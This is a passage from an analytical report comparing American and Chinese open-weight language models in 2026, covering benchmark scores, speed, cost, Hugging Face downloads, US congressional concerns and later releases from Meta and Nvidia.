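Muse Glimmer scored three points higher than Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B, but Muse Glimmer is a dense model and uses about ten times as many parameters for each token. Alibaba's dense model, Qwen3.6 27B, is a fairer comparison. It is slightly smaller than Muse Glimmer and scored three points higher. The fairer comparison for Lightning is the 35B Qwen, which activates about as many parameters and scored eight points higher than Lightning.

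Both releases look better when compared with earlier American models. Muse Glimmer scored five points more than Google's Gemma 4 31B and 21 more than Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous open-weight model. It was within a point of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Lightning scored nine points more than Nano, which is the same size, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that it matched gpt-oss-120b, which has almost four times as many parameters.

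Muse Glimmer stayed close behind Alibaba for about a week. By 17 August Alibaba had released Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 52 on its highest reasoning setting. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "a truly astonishing model" and noted that DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both many times larger, were only one point ahead. Qwen3.8 27B has slightly fewer parameters than Muse Glimmer, so it can run on much the same home hardware. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 35, the same as Muse Glimmer with reasoning on high, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparação de modelos pequenos de IA de pesos abertos (4B-40B)*, a table of small open-weight models.

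Competition at this size matters more than it once did. In *August 2026.3*, a newsletter that compared the three new models, nezhar (2026) argued that about 30 billion parameters was becoming the default for open models because it allowed real agentic work on a single graphics processor.

Neither American release competes with the largest Chinese models. Kimi K3 scored 22 points more than Muse Glimmer and 33 more than Lightning, as expected from a much larger model. A better measure of the national gap is the best large open model from each country. In late July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparación de modelos con pesos abiertos* listed Thinking Machines' Inkling as the top American model at 41, with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 38. Kimi K3 was 16 points above Inkling, and Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi and DeepSeek also had models ahead of Inkling.

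Chinese labs were also improving quickly. DeepSeek's retrained V4 Flash, dated 31 July, scored 50, up from 40 for the April preview (*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 56, ten points more than its predecessor (The Decoder, *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August with a score of 60 (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). Its three-point lead over Kimi K3 may partly reflect a change in the test version. On a later version in October, the two models were one point apart (Artificial Analysis, *Comparação de modelos grandes de IA de pesos abertos (>150B)*).

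### Speed

Lightning does much better when speed counts. These are the speeds that Artificial Analysis measured on hosted services in August:

| Model | Tokens per second | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | about 670 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 122 | 32 |
| Muse Glimmer (high) | 109 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (low) | 64 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 56 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh) | 53 | 52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35 | 30 |

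Nvidia says Lightning wins the "accuracy-versus-speed Pareto frontier" on the index. A model is on a Pareto frontier if no rival beats it on both measures, so several models can be on the frontier and none wins it. Five of the seven entries in the table qualify, including Muse Glimmer and Lightning. Qwen3.6 27B dropped off when Qwen3.8 27B arrived, because the newer model on its low setting was both faster and more accurate. Both American models stayed on because Qwen3.8 was slower than either.

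Tokens per second is an incomplete measure of speed because a fast model may also generate more tokens. Artificial Analysis therefore reports the average time per index task, calculated by dividing the tokens a model generates by its speed. Lightning took about half a minute, compared with 3.5 minutes for Qwen3.6 35B A3B, 5.8 for Gemma 4 31B and 7.3 for Qwen3.6 27B. These figures exclude the wait for the first token and other overhead, so an agent that spends much of its time waiting for tools would gain less from a faster model.

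Multiplying those times by the speeds suggests that Lightning used roughly 20,000 tokens per task, the 35B Qwen 26,000, Qwen3.6 27B 25,000 and Gemma 12,000. Lightning used somewhat fewer tokens than the Qwen models, but most of its time advantage came from generating them faster.

The speed of 670 tokens per second comes from a pre-release server at one hosting company, DeepInfra, running the compressed version of the model. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3.5 Lightningの知能、性能、料金の分析*, gives 258 tokens per second. At that speed, Lightning would take about 1.3 minutes to generate 20,000 tokens, making it nearly three times as fast as the 35B Qwen rather than seven.

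Customers who don't need the weights have less reason to choose Lightning, given the closed models available. Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took about as long per task as Lightning and scored 37. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52 and took under two minutes per task.

### Cost

Providers charge the most for output tokens and the least for input tokens the server has already stored, so Artificial Analysis publishes a blended price. It assumes that out of every ten tokens, seven are stored input, two are new input and one is output. On this basis, Muse Glimmer cost about $0.2 per million tokens in August, Qwen3.8 27B $0.4, Qwen3.6 35B A3B $0.6, Qwen3.6 27B $0.9 and Kimi K3 $2.3.

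Some large Chinese models were as cheap. In the July table, the April version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about $0.1, ran at 122 tokens per second and scored 40, making it cheaper, slightly faster and more capable than Muse Glimmer, at least as a hosted service. Muse Glimmer's advantage is that people can run it on their own machines, while V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, is far too large for a home computer.

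A low price per token can also be misleading if a model uses many tokens per task. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3's cost at $0.94 per index task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. Kimi K3 used about 132 million output tokens for the whole index, a fifth fewer than Kimi K2.6, but it cost more, mainly because Moonshot had raised the price of output from $4 to $15 per million tokens.

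For the two American models, the available costs per task come from version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in late October with harder tests. Lightning's tokens were by then much cheaper, at $0.06 per million for input and $0.20 for output, compared with $0.30 and $1.20 for Muse Glimmer, but Lightning cost more per task, at $0.29 compared with $0.21. Lightning generated 77.8 million tokens over the whole index, about twice Muse Glimmer's 39.5 million. The extra tokens also offset most of its speed advantage, and it took 4.2 minutes per task compared with Muse Glimmer's 4.8. Artificial Analysis also lists $0.21 as Muse Glimmer's blended price per million tokens, so either that price or the cost per task may be an error.

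Alibaba's small model is expensive by comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model takes 28.8 minutes and costs $3.53 per task on the highest reasoning setting. Someone running it at home would pay no hosting bill but would still have to wait, and Muse Glimmer may be the better choice for simple jobs.

### Other independent measures

At its launch, Kimi K3 took first place for web development on Arena, where people compare the work of two models and vote for the better one. It also came first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows that span several business applications, and second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects. Artificial Analysis ran both tests, but neither was part of the index in August, so Kimi K3's high standing does not depend on one choice of tests.

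For small models, Artificial Analysis has a second composite, the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis bases it on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each model is at the same time. In the simplest form of the theory:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. The software finds the values that best fit all the results, so no one has to choose weights in advance. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* gives Muse Glimmer 268 on this scale and Qwen3.6 35B A3B 260. The two models are in the same order as in August, but the check is only partly independent because the same company ran the tests.

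Meta matched the Chinese leaders more clearly on openness. Artificial Analysis, which rates how much of a model's weights, data and methods its developer makes available, gave Muse Glimmer 44 out of 100, the same score as GLM-5.2 and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash. Muse Glimmer scored higher than Llama 4 Maverick because Meta gave it a permissive licence and described its methods in detail.

### What one score hides

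A three-point gap on the index can conceal much larger differences in both directions. The weights make it possible to calculate how much each test contributed to Muse Glimmer's deficit against Qwen3.6 27B:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6 27B | Effect on Muse Glimmer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (rating) | 953 | 1141 | −1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 52% | 61% | −1.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 18% | 51% | −1.3 |
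| GPQA Diamond | 83.5% | 84.2% | 0.0 |
| AA-LCR | 80.0% | 73.3% | +0.4 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 24% | 17% | +1.0 |

These add up to a deficit of about 3.3 points, so the remaining tests must have made little difference overall. With more weight on the banking test and less on office work, Muse Glimmer could have had the higher composite score. On the usual Elo scale, a 188-point gap means the judges would prefer Qwen's office work about three times in four. For a user who wants an agent to write reports, that gap matters far more than the three-point difference in the composite.

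Muse Glimmer's most worrying result is its rate of false answers. When it did not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 82% of the time instead of declining, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6 27B. The two models answered about as many questions correctly, so the difference lies in how often they decline. This part of AA-Omniscience has a weight of only 4%, so even a model that never declined would lose at most four points.

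Lightning also trails Muse Glimmer by more on some tests than on others. LLMBase, a site that republishes Artificial Analysis's results, lists Lightning at 74.3% on the graduate-level science test, nine points below Muse Glimmer. On Terminal-Bench, Lightning scored 24% to Muse Glimmer's 52%, and that test accounts for more than four points of the 11-point gap between their overall scores. Lightning is thus much weaker at long technical jobs than at answering questions, which fits Nvidia's intention to have a larger model do the planning.

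The index's August tests were mainly in English and in text, so Muse Glimmer got no credit for reading images, on which it scored 74% in a separate test, MMMU-Pro. The index also didn't measure how well a model performs after retraining. Nvidia had worked with the code-review company CodeRabbit and the legal AI company Harvey to train Lightning for their fields, and a specialised version might do better there than its general score suggests.

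### Settings, hosts and leaked questions

Changing a model's reasoning setting can move its score by more than the gap between rival models. Qwen3.8 27B scored 35 without reasoning, 43 on low, 44 on medium and 52 on xhigh. Qwen3.6 35B A3B scored 32 with reasoning on and 25 with it off, and the lower score was still one point above Lightning's with reasoning on. A fair comparison would give each model the same time or the same number of tokens, but Artificial Analysis uses each developer's own limits.

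The number of steps a test allows also affects scores. In June, Artificial Analysis raised the limit on GDPval-AA from 100 turns to 250. According to The Decoder, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, up from its predecessor's 14, and its rating was 468 points higher. Under the conversion formula, that adds 4.7 points to its index score, nearly half of the model's ten-point rise. The extra steps may well have produced better work, but they also made the model slower and more expensive.

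The same weights can perform differently on different servers, because hosting companies compress models and choose their own settings. Artificial Analysis measures this by repeating parts of three tests on each company's service and comparing the results with those from a copy it hosts itself. Lightning seems to lose little from Nvidia's own compression, since the 4-bit version also scored 24.

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is harder to measure. Most of the August index came from public datasets. Version 5 was the first to draw mainly on private ones, which are harder for developers to train on. On that version Qwen3.8 27B scored 20, while Muse Glimmer and Lightning each scored 6, so leaked questions do not seem to explain Alibaba's lead among small models. Muse Glimmer's 11-point lead over Lightning disappeared, but the new tests are also much harder.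 When two models fail nearly every question, their scores will be close even if they differ widely on easier work.

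## Downloads and use of American and Chinese open models

The best-scoring model is not always the most used, because developers also care about price, whether a model fits their hardware, and how many other people have already worked out how to use it. On most measures of use, Chinese open models were ahead of American ones well before August 2026. Most of the figures end in the spring, so they describe the market before Muse Glimmer and Lightning were released. Only a few counts show how people received the two models.

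### Downloads from Hugging Face

Alibaba's Qwen family passed Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, counted 325.4 million downloads for Qwen by that month and 323.7 million for Llama. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million and Llama 476 million.

Total downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models slightly earlier, in late July 2025. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. These totals count downloads since November 2023, including many of models that few people still use. In the 12 months to March 2026, Chinese models gained about 1.05 billion downloads, nearly twice the gain of about 546 million for American models.

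*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found a much narrower gap. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Those shares cover everything on the site, while Lambert and Brand left out image generators and other models that don't write text. The Stanford period also ends just as China was pulling ahead.

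China's lead depends on Qwen. Without it, the Chinese total in March would have been about 208 million downloads, less than a third of the American total. Much of Qwen's total comes from very small models. Six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

The picture changes when models compete only with others of similar size. These were the most-downloaded models in each of Lambert and Brand's size classes on 23 May 2026:

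| Parameters | Model | Country | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108.0 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | China | 206.8 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | US | 152.4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | US | 68.3 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | US | 21.6 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | US | 37.8 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 24.8 |

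American models led four of the seven classes, including the one that Muse Glimmer and Lightning joined in August. Among the ten most-downloaded models in that class, the five Chinese models had a total of 136 million downloads and the four American models had 119 million. The two Llama models in the table date from 2024, so they have had longer to accumulate downloads than newer models.

### What a download count measures

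Lambert and Brand count any request to Hugging Face for a model's files as a download. The request may come from a person who wants to try the model, a bot, or a company's testing software that fetches a fresh copy every time it runs. Programmers prefer small models for automated tests because they load quickly, so repeat downloads inflate the figures for small models most and probably exaggerate Qwen's lead.

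Other uses add little or nothing to Hugging Face's download counts. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy. Cloud providers also keep copies, and people who use a model through an API download nothing. The counts also exclude downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese alternative to Hugging Face. These gaps matter most for very large models such as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves.

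Hugging Face's public pages show downloads over the previous 30 days, so a model's figure can fall while its total keeps rising. These figures are not comparable with Lambert and Brand's cumulative totals. Sun, the Chinese researcher who wrote about the July letter, treats Hugging Face data as a sign of how fast Chinese models are spreading among developers, but warns that it does not measure commercial market share.

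### Derivatives and hosted traffic

Retraining a model takes more commitment than downloading it. Hugging Face lets people who upload an adapted model name the model it was based on, so researchers can count each model's derivatives. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023, 63% in September 2025 and 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 69% that month, while Llama had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

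The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to the commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Companies often keep their adapted models private, so counts of public derivatives reflect use by researchers and hobbyists more than use by businesses. The counts also exclude influence through training data. For example, Lightning was trained partly on text generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models, but it is not a derivative of either.

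The best public evidence on traffic comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hosting companies. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens there. The Chinese share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, which may mean only that no Llama model was still in the top ten.

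These shares can change quickly. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model had 27.2% of the traffic. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may follow price and fashion more closely than a company with a long cloud contract. The percentages exclude closed models, so China's 72.7% is a share of open-model traffic, not of all AI use on the site.

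AI World's July analysis, *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), found that the American company Nvidia had published over 600 repositories on Hugging Face in a year. That was more than anyone else, even after excluding repositories that attracted little interest. A repository may hold a model, a dataset or a tool. Nvidia funds the research programme behind the analysis, though AI World says the company had no control over the data or conclusions.

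The ranking measures how much Nvidia publishes rather than how much people use its models. Nvidia also puts different versions of one model in separate repositories, as it did with the full-precision and compressed versions of Lightning. On use, AI World writes that Chinese families "currently dominate", a finding that runs against its sponsor's interests. It counted more than 1,700 public retrained versions of Qwen3-8B, compared with over 1,100 for Google's tiny Gemma 3 270M and over 500 each for Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b.

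### Downloads since August

Muse Glimmer had about 521,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the 13 days between its release and 23 August. This count excludes the compressed files that most home users need, which Meta publishes in a separate repository.

Lambert and Brand have a way of judging such a number, which they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

relative adoption = a model's downloads after t days / the tenth-highest downloads in its size class after t days

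Lambert and Brand take their reference figures from models released earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, which is in the same class as Muse Glimmer, had 2.1 million downloads after 14 days and a score of 12.1. This implies that the tenth-highest figure at that age was about 173,000, which gives Muse Glimmer a score of about 3. That was a good start, but Qwen3.5-35B had four times as many downloads at almost the same age. The gap may be smaller, because Lambert and Brand add up the downloads of all official versions of a model.

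Other American models have done much better on this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after 60 days, compared with 6.7 for a Qwen3.5 model of about the same size. The American scores are high partly because that size class has fewer popular models, so a successful one stands out. Even so, developers were evidently still trying good American models when they appeared.

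LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, publishes its own download counts. Its pages showed 11,400 downloads for Lightning and 36,100 for Muse Glimmer. The counts are undated and may come from different days, so they allow only a rough comparison. LM Studio's users are also closer to Meta's intended audience than to Nvidia's.

Nvidia reports about 19 million Hugging Face downloads across its 50 most popular Nemotron repositories in the 30 days to August 2026. Lightning was available for at most a small part of that period. The Nemotron total is about an eighth of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads in February, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5.

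Nemotron's use seems to be growing quickly, but the available figures don't show how quickly. Lambert and Brand counted 30.7 million downloads of Nvidia's models between August 2025 and late March 2026, or roughly 4 million a month. Nvidia's count also includes Nemotron models for speech recognition and document search, which Lambert and Brand mostly leave out.

Nvidia also lets developers call its models on its servers for free. Over 30 days it recorded 65 million calls to Nemotron 3 Super, 52 million to Ultra, 12 million to Nano and 8 million to a multimodal version of Nano. Download counts don't include these calls. But one agent can make thousands of calls in a single job, so the 137 million calls could come from fairly few users.

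### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so these cases do not show how common such use is.

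Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. Anysphere had already acknowledged building Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's questions for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

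The committees reviewed company documents and evaluations and concluded that businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and performed almost as well as the best American systems. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* gives a similar explanation, estimating that users get about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. A support assistant that answers routine questions may not need the other 10%.

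Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Sales figures therefore miss this kind of use, and download counts may record it as only a few requests.

The committees also found that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance customers want. They published this finding three months after Meta's and Nvidia's releases, but it is weak evidence that the releases had failed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, so a company that decided to switch in August might not have finished by November.

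### What adoption means for American influence

Meinhardt and colleagues think Chinese open models could make people around the world less reliant on American companies that sell access to their models through APIs. The effect may be greatest in low- and middle-income countries, where developers need models that are affordable and good enough, but it extends to richer countries too. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model.

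Meinhardt and colleagues add that open weights do not necessarily free a user from the supplier. Huawei markets DeepSeek models through its cloud services in South Africa, and a customer there depends on Huawei's servers even though the model is free to download. Airbnb also uses Chinese weights, but on servers in the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to look closely at how people deploy the models before acting.

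Williams (2026), writing for the Washington think-tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States staked its leadership on frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The signers of the July letter said that leadership should be judged by how widely AI spreads, and by that standard the download figures are more troubling for Washington than benchmark results. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* treats open models as a source of soft power and recommends more support for American ones.

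The House committees compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They think models could be harder to remove, because anyone can adapt and rename one and build it into other products. The comparison is weaker in that a network operator keeps needing parts and updates from its supplier, whereas Airbnb can keep running its copy of Qwen without Alibaba's help. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

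In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, industry experts rejected the inquiry as politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times has an obvious interest in defending Chinese exports, but the point about costs is hard to dispute if companies chose these models partly to save money.

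A less partisan objection is that much of the money spent on running Chinese models stays in America. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, it pays the server company, not Alibaba. Some of that money reaches Nvidia, and Sun notes that data centres brought in $193.7 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in the 2026 financial year. So a Chinese model can be popular in the United States without bringing its developer any income or control.

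Chinese developers may not accept unpaid use of their models for long. The House committees say the developers have begun to seek payment, and cite new licences, such as Kimi K3's, that require some large users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Webster, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, thinks the Chinese government has yet to decide how to balance openness with control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Xi called for both in his July speech in Shanghai.

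If Beijing did restrict new releases, American companies could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind. Companies that wanted newer open weights would then have a strong reason to switch to American models, if good enough ones existed.

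## What Meta and Nvidia spent and released afterwards

Muse Glimmer and Lightning are too small to show whether Meta and Nvidia were trying to catch up with Moonshot. A 30-billion-parameter model can be useful and good for business regardless of who leads among the largest models. The two companies' later spending and releases are better evidence. A company that wanted to close the gap would publish larger models, fund the next ones and release them before the Chinese labs advanced further. By early December, Meta and Nvidia had both published larger models and Nvidia had spent billions, but the Chinese labs had also advanced.

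### Meta's pledge

On 10 August Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its newest closed model, "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica put it. Meta released them on 15 October, more than nine weeks later, as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, or about 27 times the size of Muse Glimmer. Muse Spark Open can read images, accepts a million tokens of context and is meant for long coding and agent jobs.

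Meta calls the model "the open-weight version of Muse Spark" in its launch post but doesn't say which version. Because Muse Spark 1.3 was already out, many observers suspected that safety training had damaged a newer model. Lambert thinks the model is much more likely to be version 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its Intelligence Index score by only a point. When Muse Glimmer came out, Alexandr Wang had said that Meta was preparing to open 1.2. The file name of the launch post's preview image, which includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights", is another small clue. Meta almost certainly did release 1.2 as promised, though late and in altered form.

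The delay mattered because Meta had newer models by the time it released the weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) was already directing readers to its results for Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, and Meta unveiled two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, a few days before the October release. Customers had been able to use Muse Spark 1.2 for ten weeks before anyone could download it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. It took at most five weeks to do the same for the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which launched as a closed model in October and had its weights released by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

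Meta's main selling point for Muse Spark Open was that it runs on desktop computers. Two of Apple's Mac Studios with M5 Ultra chips have up to a terabyte of memory between them. At 16 bits each, the model's 816 billion parameters take 1.6 terabytes, so the desktop version must use roughly 8 bits per parameter or fewer. At 8 bits, the 42 billion active parameters take 42 gigabytes. A chip that reads 1.2 terabytes a second can read them about 29 times a second, which would limit one machine to about 29 tokens per second, or two machines to twice that if they split the reading perfectly. This is slow compared with a hosted service but usable, and Meta's testers had the model fix bugs in an iPhone app and edit video entirely on the two computers.

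### A stricter licence

Muse Glimmer came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. For Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote its own Muse Model License, which it says has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free. Lambert finds in it nearly every restriction he has criticised in open models over the past few years:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
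- Companies that deploy the model and take in more than $20 million a month, counting their whole business, need a separate licence.
- Users must accept Meta's list of permitted and forbidden uses.
- The conditions also apply to retrained versions and to the model's outputs.

Moonshot's threshold for Kimi K3 looks lower, at $20 million over twelve months, but it applies to companies that sell access to models. A large retailer that built either model into its shopping app would therefore seem to need Meta's permission but not Moonshot's. Airbnb and DoorDash, which the House committees criticised for using Chinese models, take in far more than $20 million a month. Companies like these, which Washington wants to win back from Qwen, would have to negotiate with Meta to use the best American open model.

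The condition on outputs is also awkward for Mark Zuckerberg, who had defended distillation in August. Lambert says the condition leaves developers unsure whether they can safely use text from Muse Spark Open to train other models. Nvidia's licence for Lightning has no such condition.

The licence's practical effect is unclear. No court has tested it, Lambert expects many developers to ignore it, and he thinks Meta will pursue only flagrant violations. It allows internal research and internal applications, but a company's lawyers may still prefer a Chinese model with simpler terms. Lambert calls the licence an unnecessary strategic risk for Meta as it tries to win developers back.

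### Safety conditions

Meta gave the open version extra safety training because it has to withstand misuse without a hosted model's filters. In the model card, Meta still recommends that developers add their own guardrails. Meta also assessed the model under its rules for the most severe risks, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and says the model met the thresholds for release.

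Outsiders could not check most of this on the day of release. Meta put detailed results in the model card but said only that the full evaluation report would be "available soon", and anyone could copy the weights before it appeared. The extra training also offers limited protection because users can retrain the model.

### Is it the most capable American open model?

Independent scores supported Meta's claim at the time. Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the Intelligence Index at its xhigh reasoning setting. On 15 October, Artificial Analysis had just named Nvidia's new Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the leading American open-weight model, with a score of 26.

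Artificial Analysis made its index harder between July and October, so scores from the two months aren't directly comparable. Kimi K3, for example, fell from 57 to 44. Inkling's July score of 41, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026), therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the claim, even though it is two points higher than Muse Spark Open's October score.

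The result was more modest against Chinese models. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi asked in the headline of *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026) whether America's strongest open model would rank only seventh in China. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 46 points, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 45, were ahead of Meta's model, as were Kimi K3, StepFun's Step 5 Preview and Ant's Ling 3.1 Flash. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was level with Meta's model and had the fewest active parameters of the models whose sizes are known.

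Meta's Muse Spark Open still cut the gap between the best American score and that of the best Chinese model with published weights from 20 points to seven. Lambert, who was not judging by the index alone, wrote that the gap had been "reduced roughly by half" and that American open models had gone from largely irrelevant at the cutting edge to "behind but relevant".

Meta's model is also cheaper, at least against its strongest competitors. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) put its cost at $0.84 per index task, against about $2 for the Chinese competition. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models with the same performance for their size. If that holds here, Meta can win developers without matching Kimi's performance.

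Mousicos (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, described the market Meta was entering as historically dominated by China. That dominance was recent, since Meta's own Llama had led Qwen in total downloads until September 2025.

### Nvidia and Poolside

Nvidia made its largest commitment to open models in late August, when it agreed to pay $6 billion to Poolside, an American start-up that makes coding models. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, which draws on a letter from Poolside to its investors, Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's employees and put $1 billion into the remaining company, valuing it at $12 billion before the investment.

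In return, Nvidia got the Model Factory, the internal system Poolside had used to develop its Laguna series of open-weight models. Gear Live reports that the engineers were to work on Nemotron. The licence is not exclusive, so Poolside can sell the same software to Nvidia's competitors. Poolside's founders are staying at the company.

One reason American open models had fallen behind was a lack of processors, as Poolside's recent history shows. At the end of 2025 the company had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 graphics processors, but it missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Nvidia has no trouble getting processors, so Poolside's methods may be more useful to Nvidia than they were to Poolside.

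The $6 billion would have been a huge sum for most open-weight developers, but it is less than 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the 2026 financial year. Nvidia had used the same kind of deal twice before, each time buying a licence, hiring staff and taking a stake. In one of those deals it paid $20 billion for the chip start-up Groq's technology for running models quickly, more than three times what it paid in the Poolside deal for a better way to build them. The form of the Poolside deal is therefore not evidence of unusual urgency about China.

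### Super VL, Bolt and Nemotron 4

Nvidia's October releases were still fairly small. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Judging by its full name, Bolt 74B A9B, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt has 74 billion, with 9 billion active. Nvidia released both within about two months of the Poolside deal, so the new engineers probably had little influence on either.

Like Lightning, Super VL is built for speed and low cost. In a November comparison by Artificial Analysis, it ran at about 300 tokens per second and cost $0.13 per million tokens, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran at 31 tokens per second and cost $1.54. A customer with millions of simple requests might choose Super VL, but it did not seriously challenge the best Chinese models.

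Nvidia launched Nemotron 4 Super, one member of the Nemotron 4 family, in December. It reportedly plans a trillion-parameter model, which would be nearly twice the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra but well under half the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Size alone is a poor guide to how such a model would rank. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists scores on the Progress Index, the composite that accounts for each question's difficulty. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 341, but Tencent's Hy4 is second with 327 and has only 774 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 324 with 552 billion. Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 scores 318, two points less than the company's 180-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Nvidia could compete near the top with a trillion parameters if it trained its model as well as Tencent and DeepSeek trained theirs.

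### The gap in November

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the harder version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, less than two weeks after Muse Spark Open came out, and nearly every score fell. The table shows the main open-weight models before and after the change. The October scores come from the final weeks of version 4, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is from version 4.3.2.

| Model | Country | Parameters (active) | October | November (version 5.0.1) |
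|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 55 | 46 |
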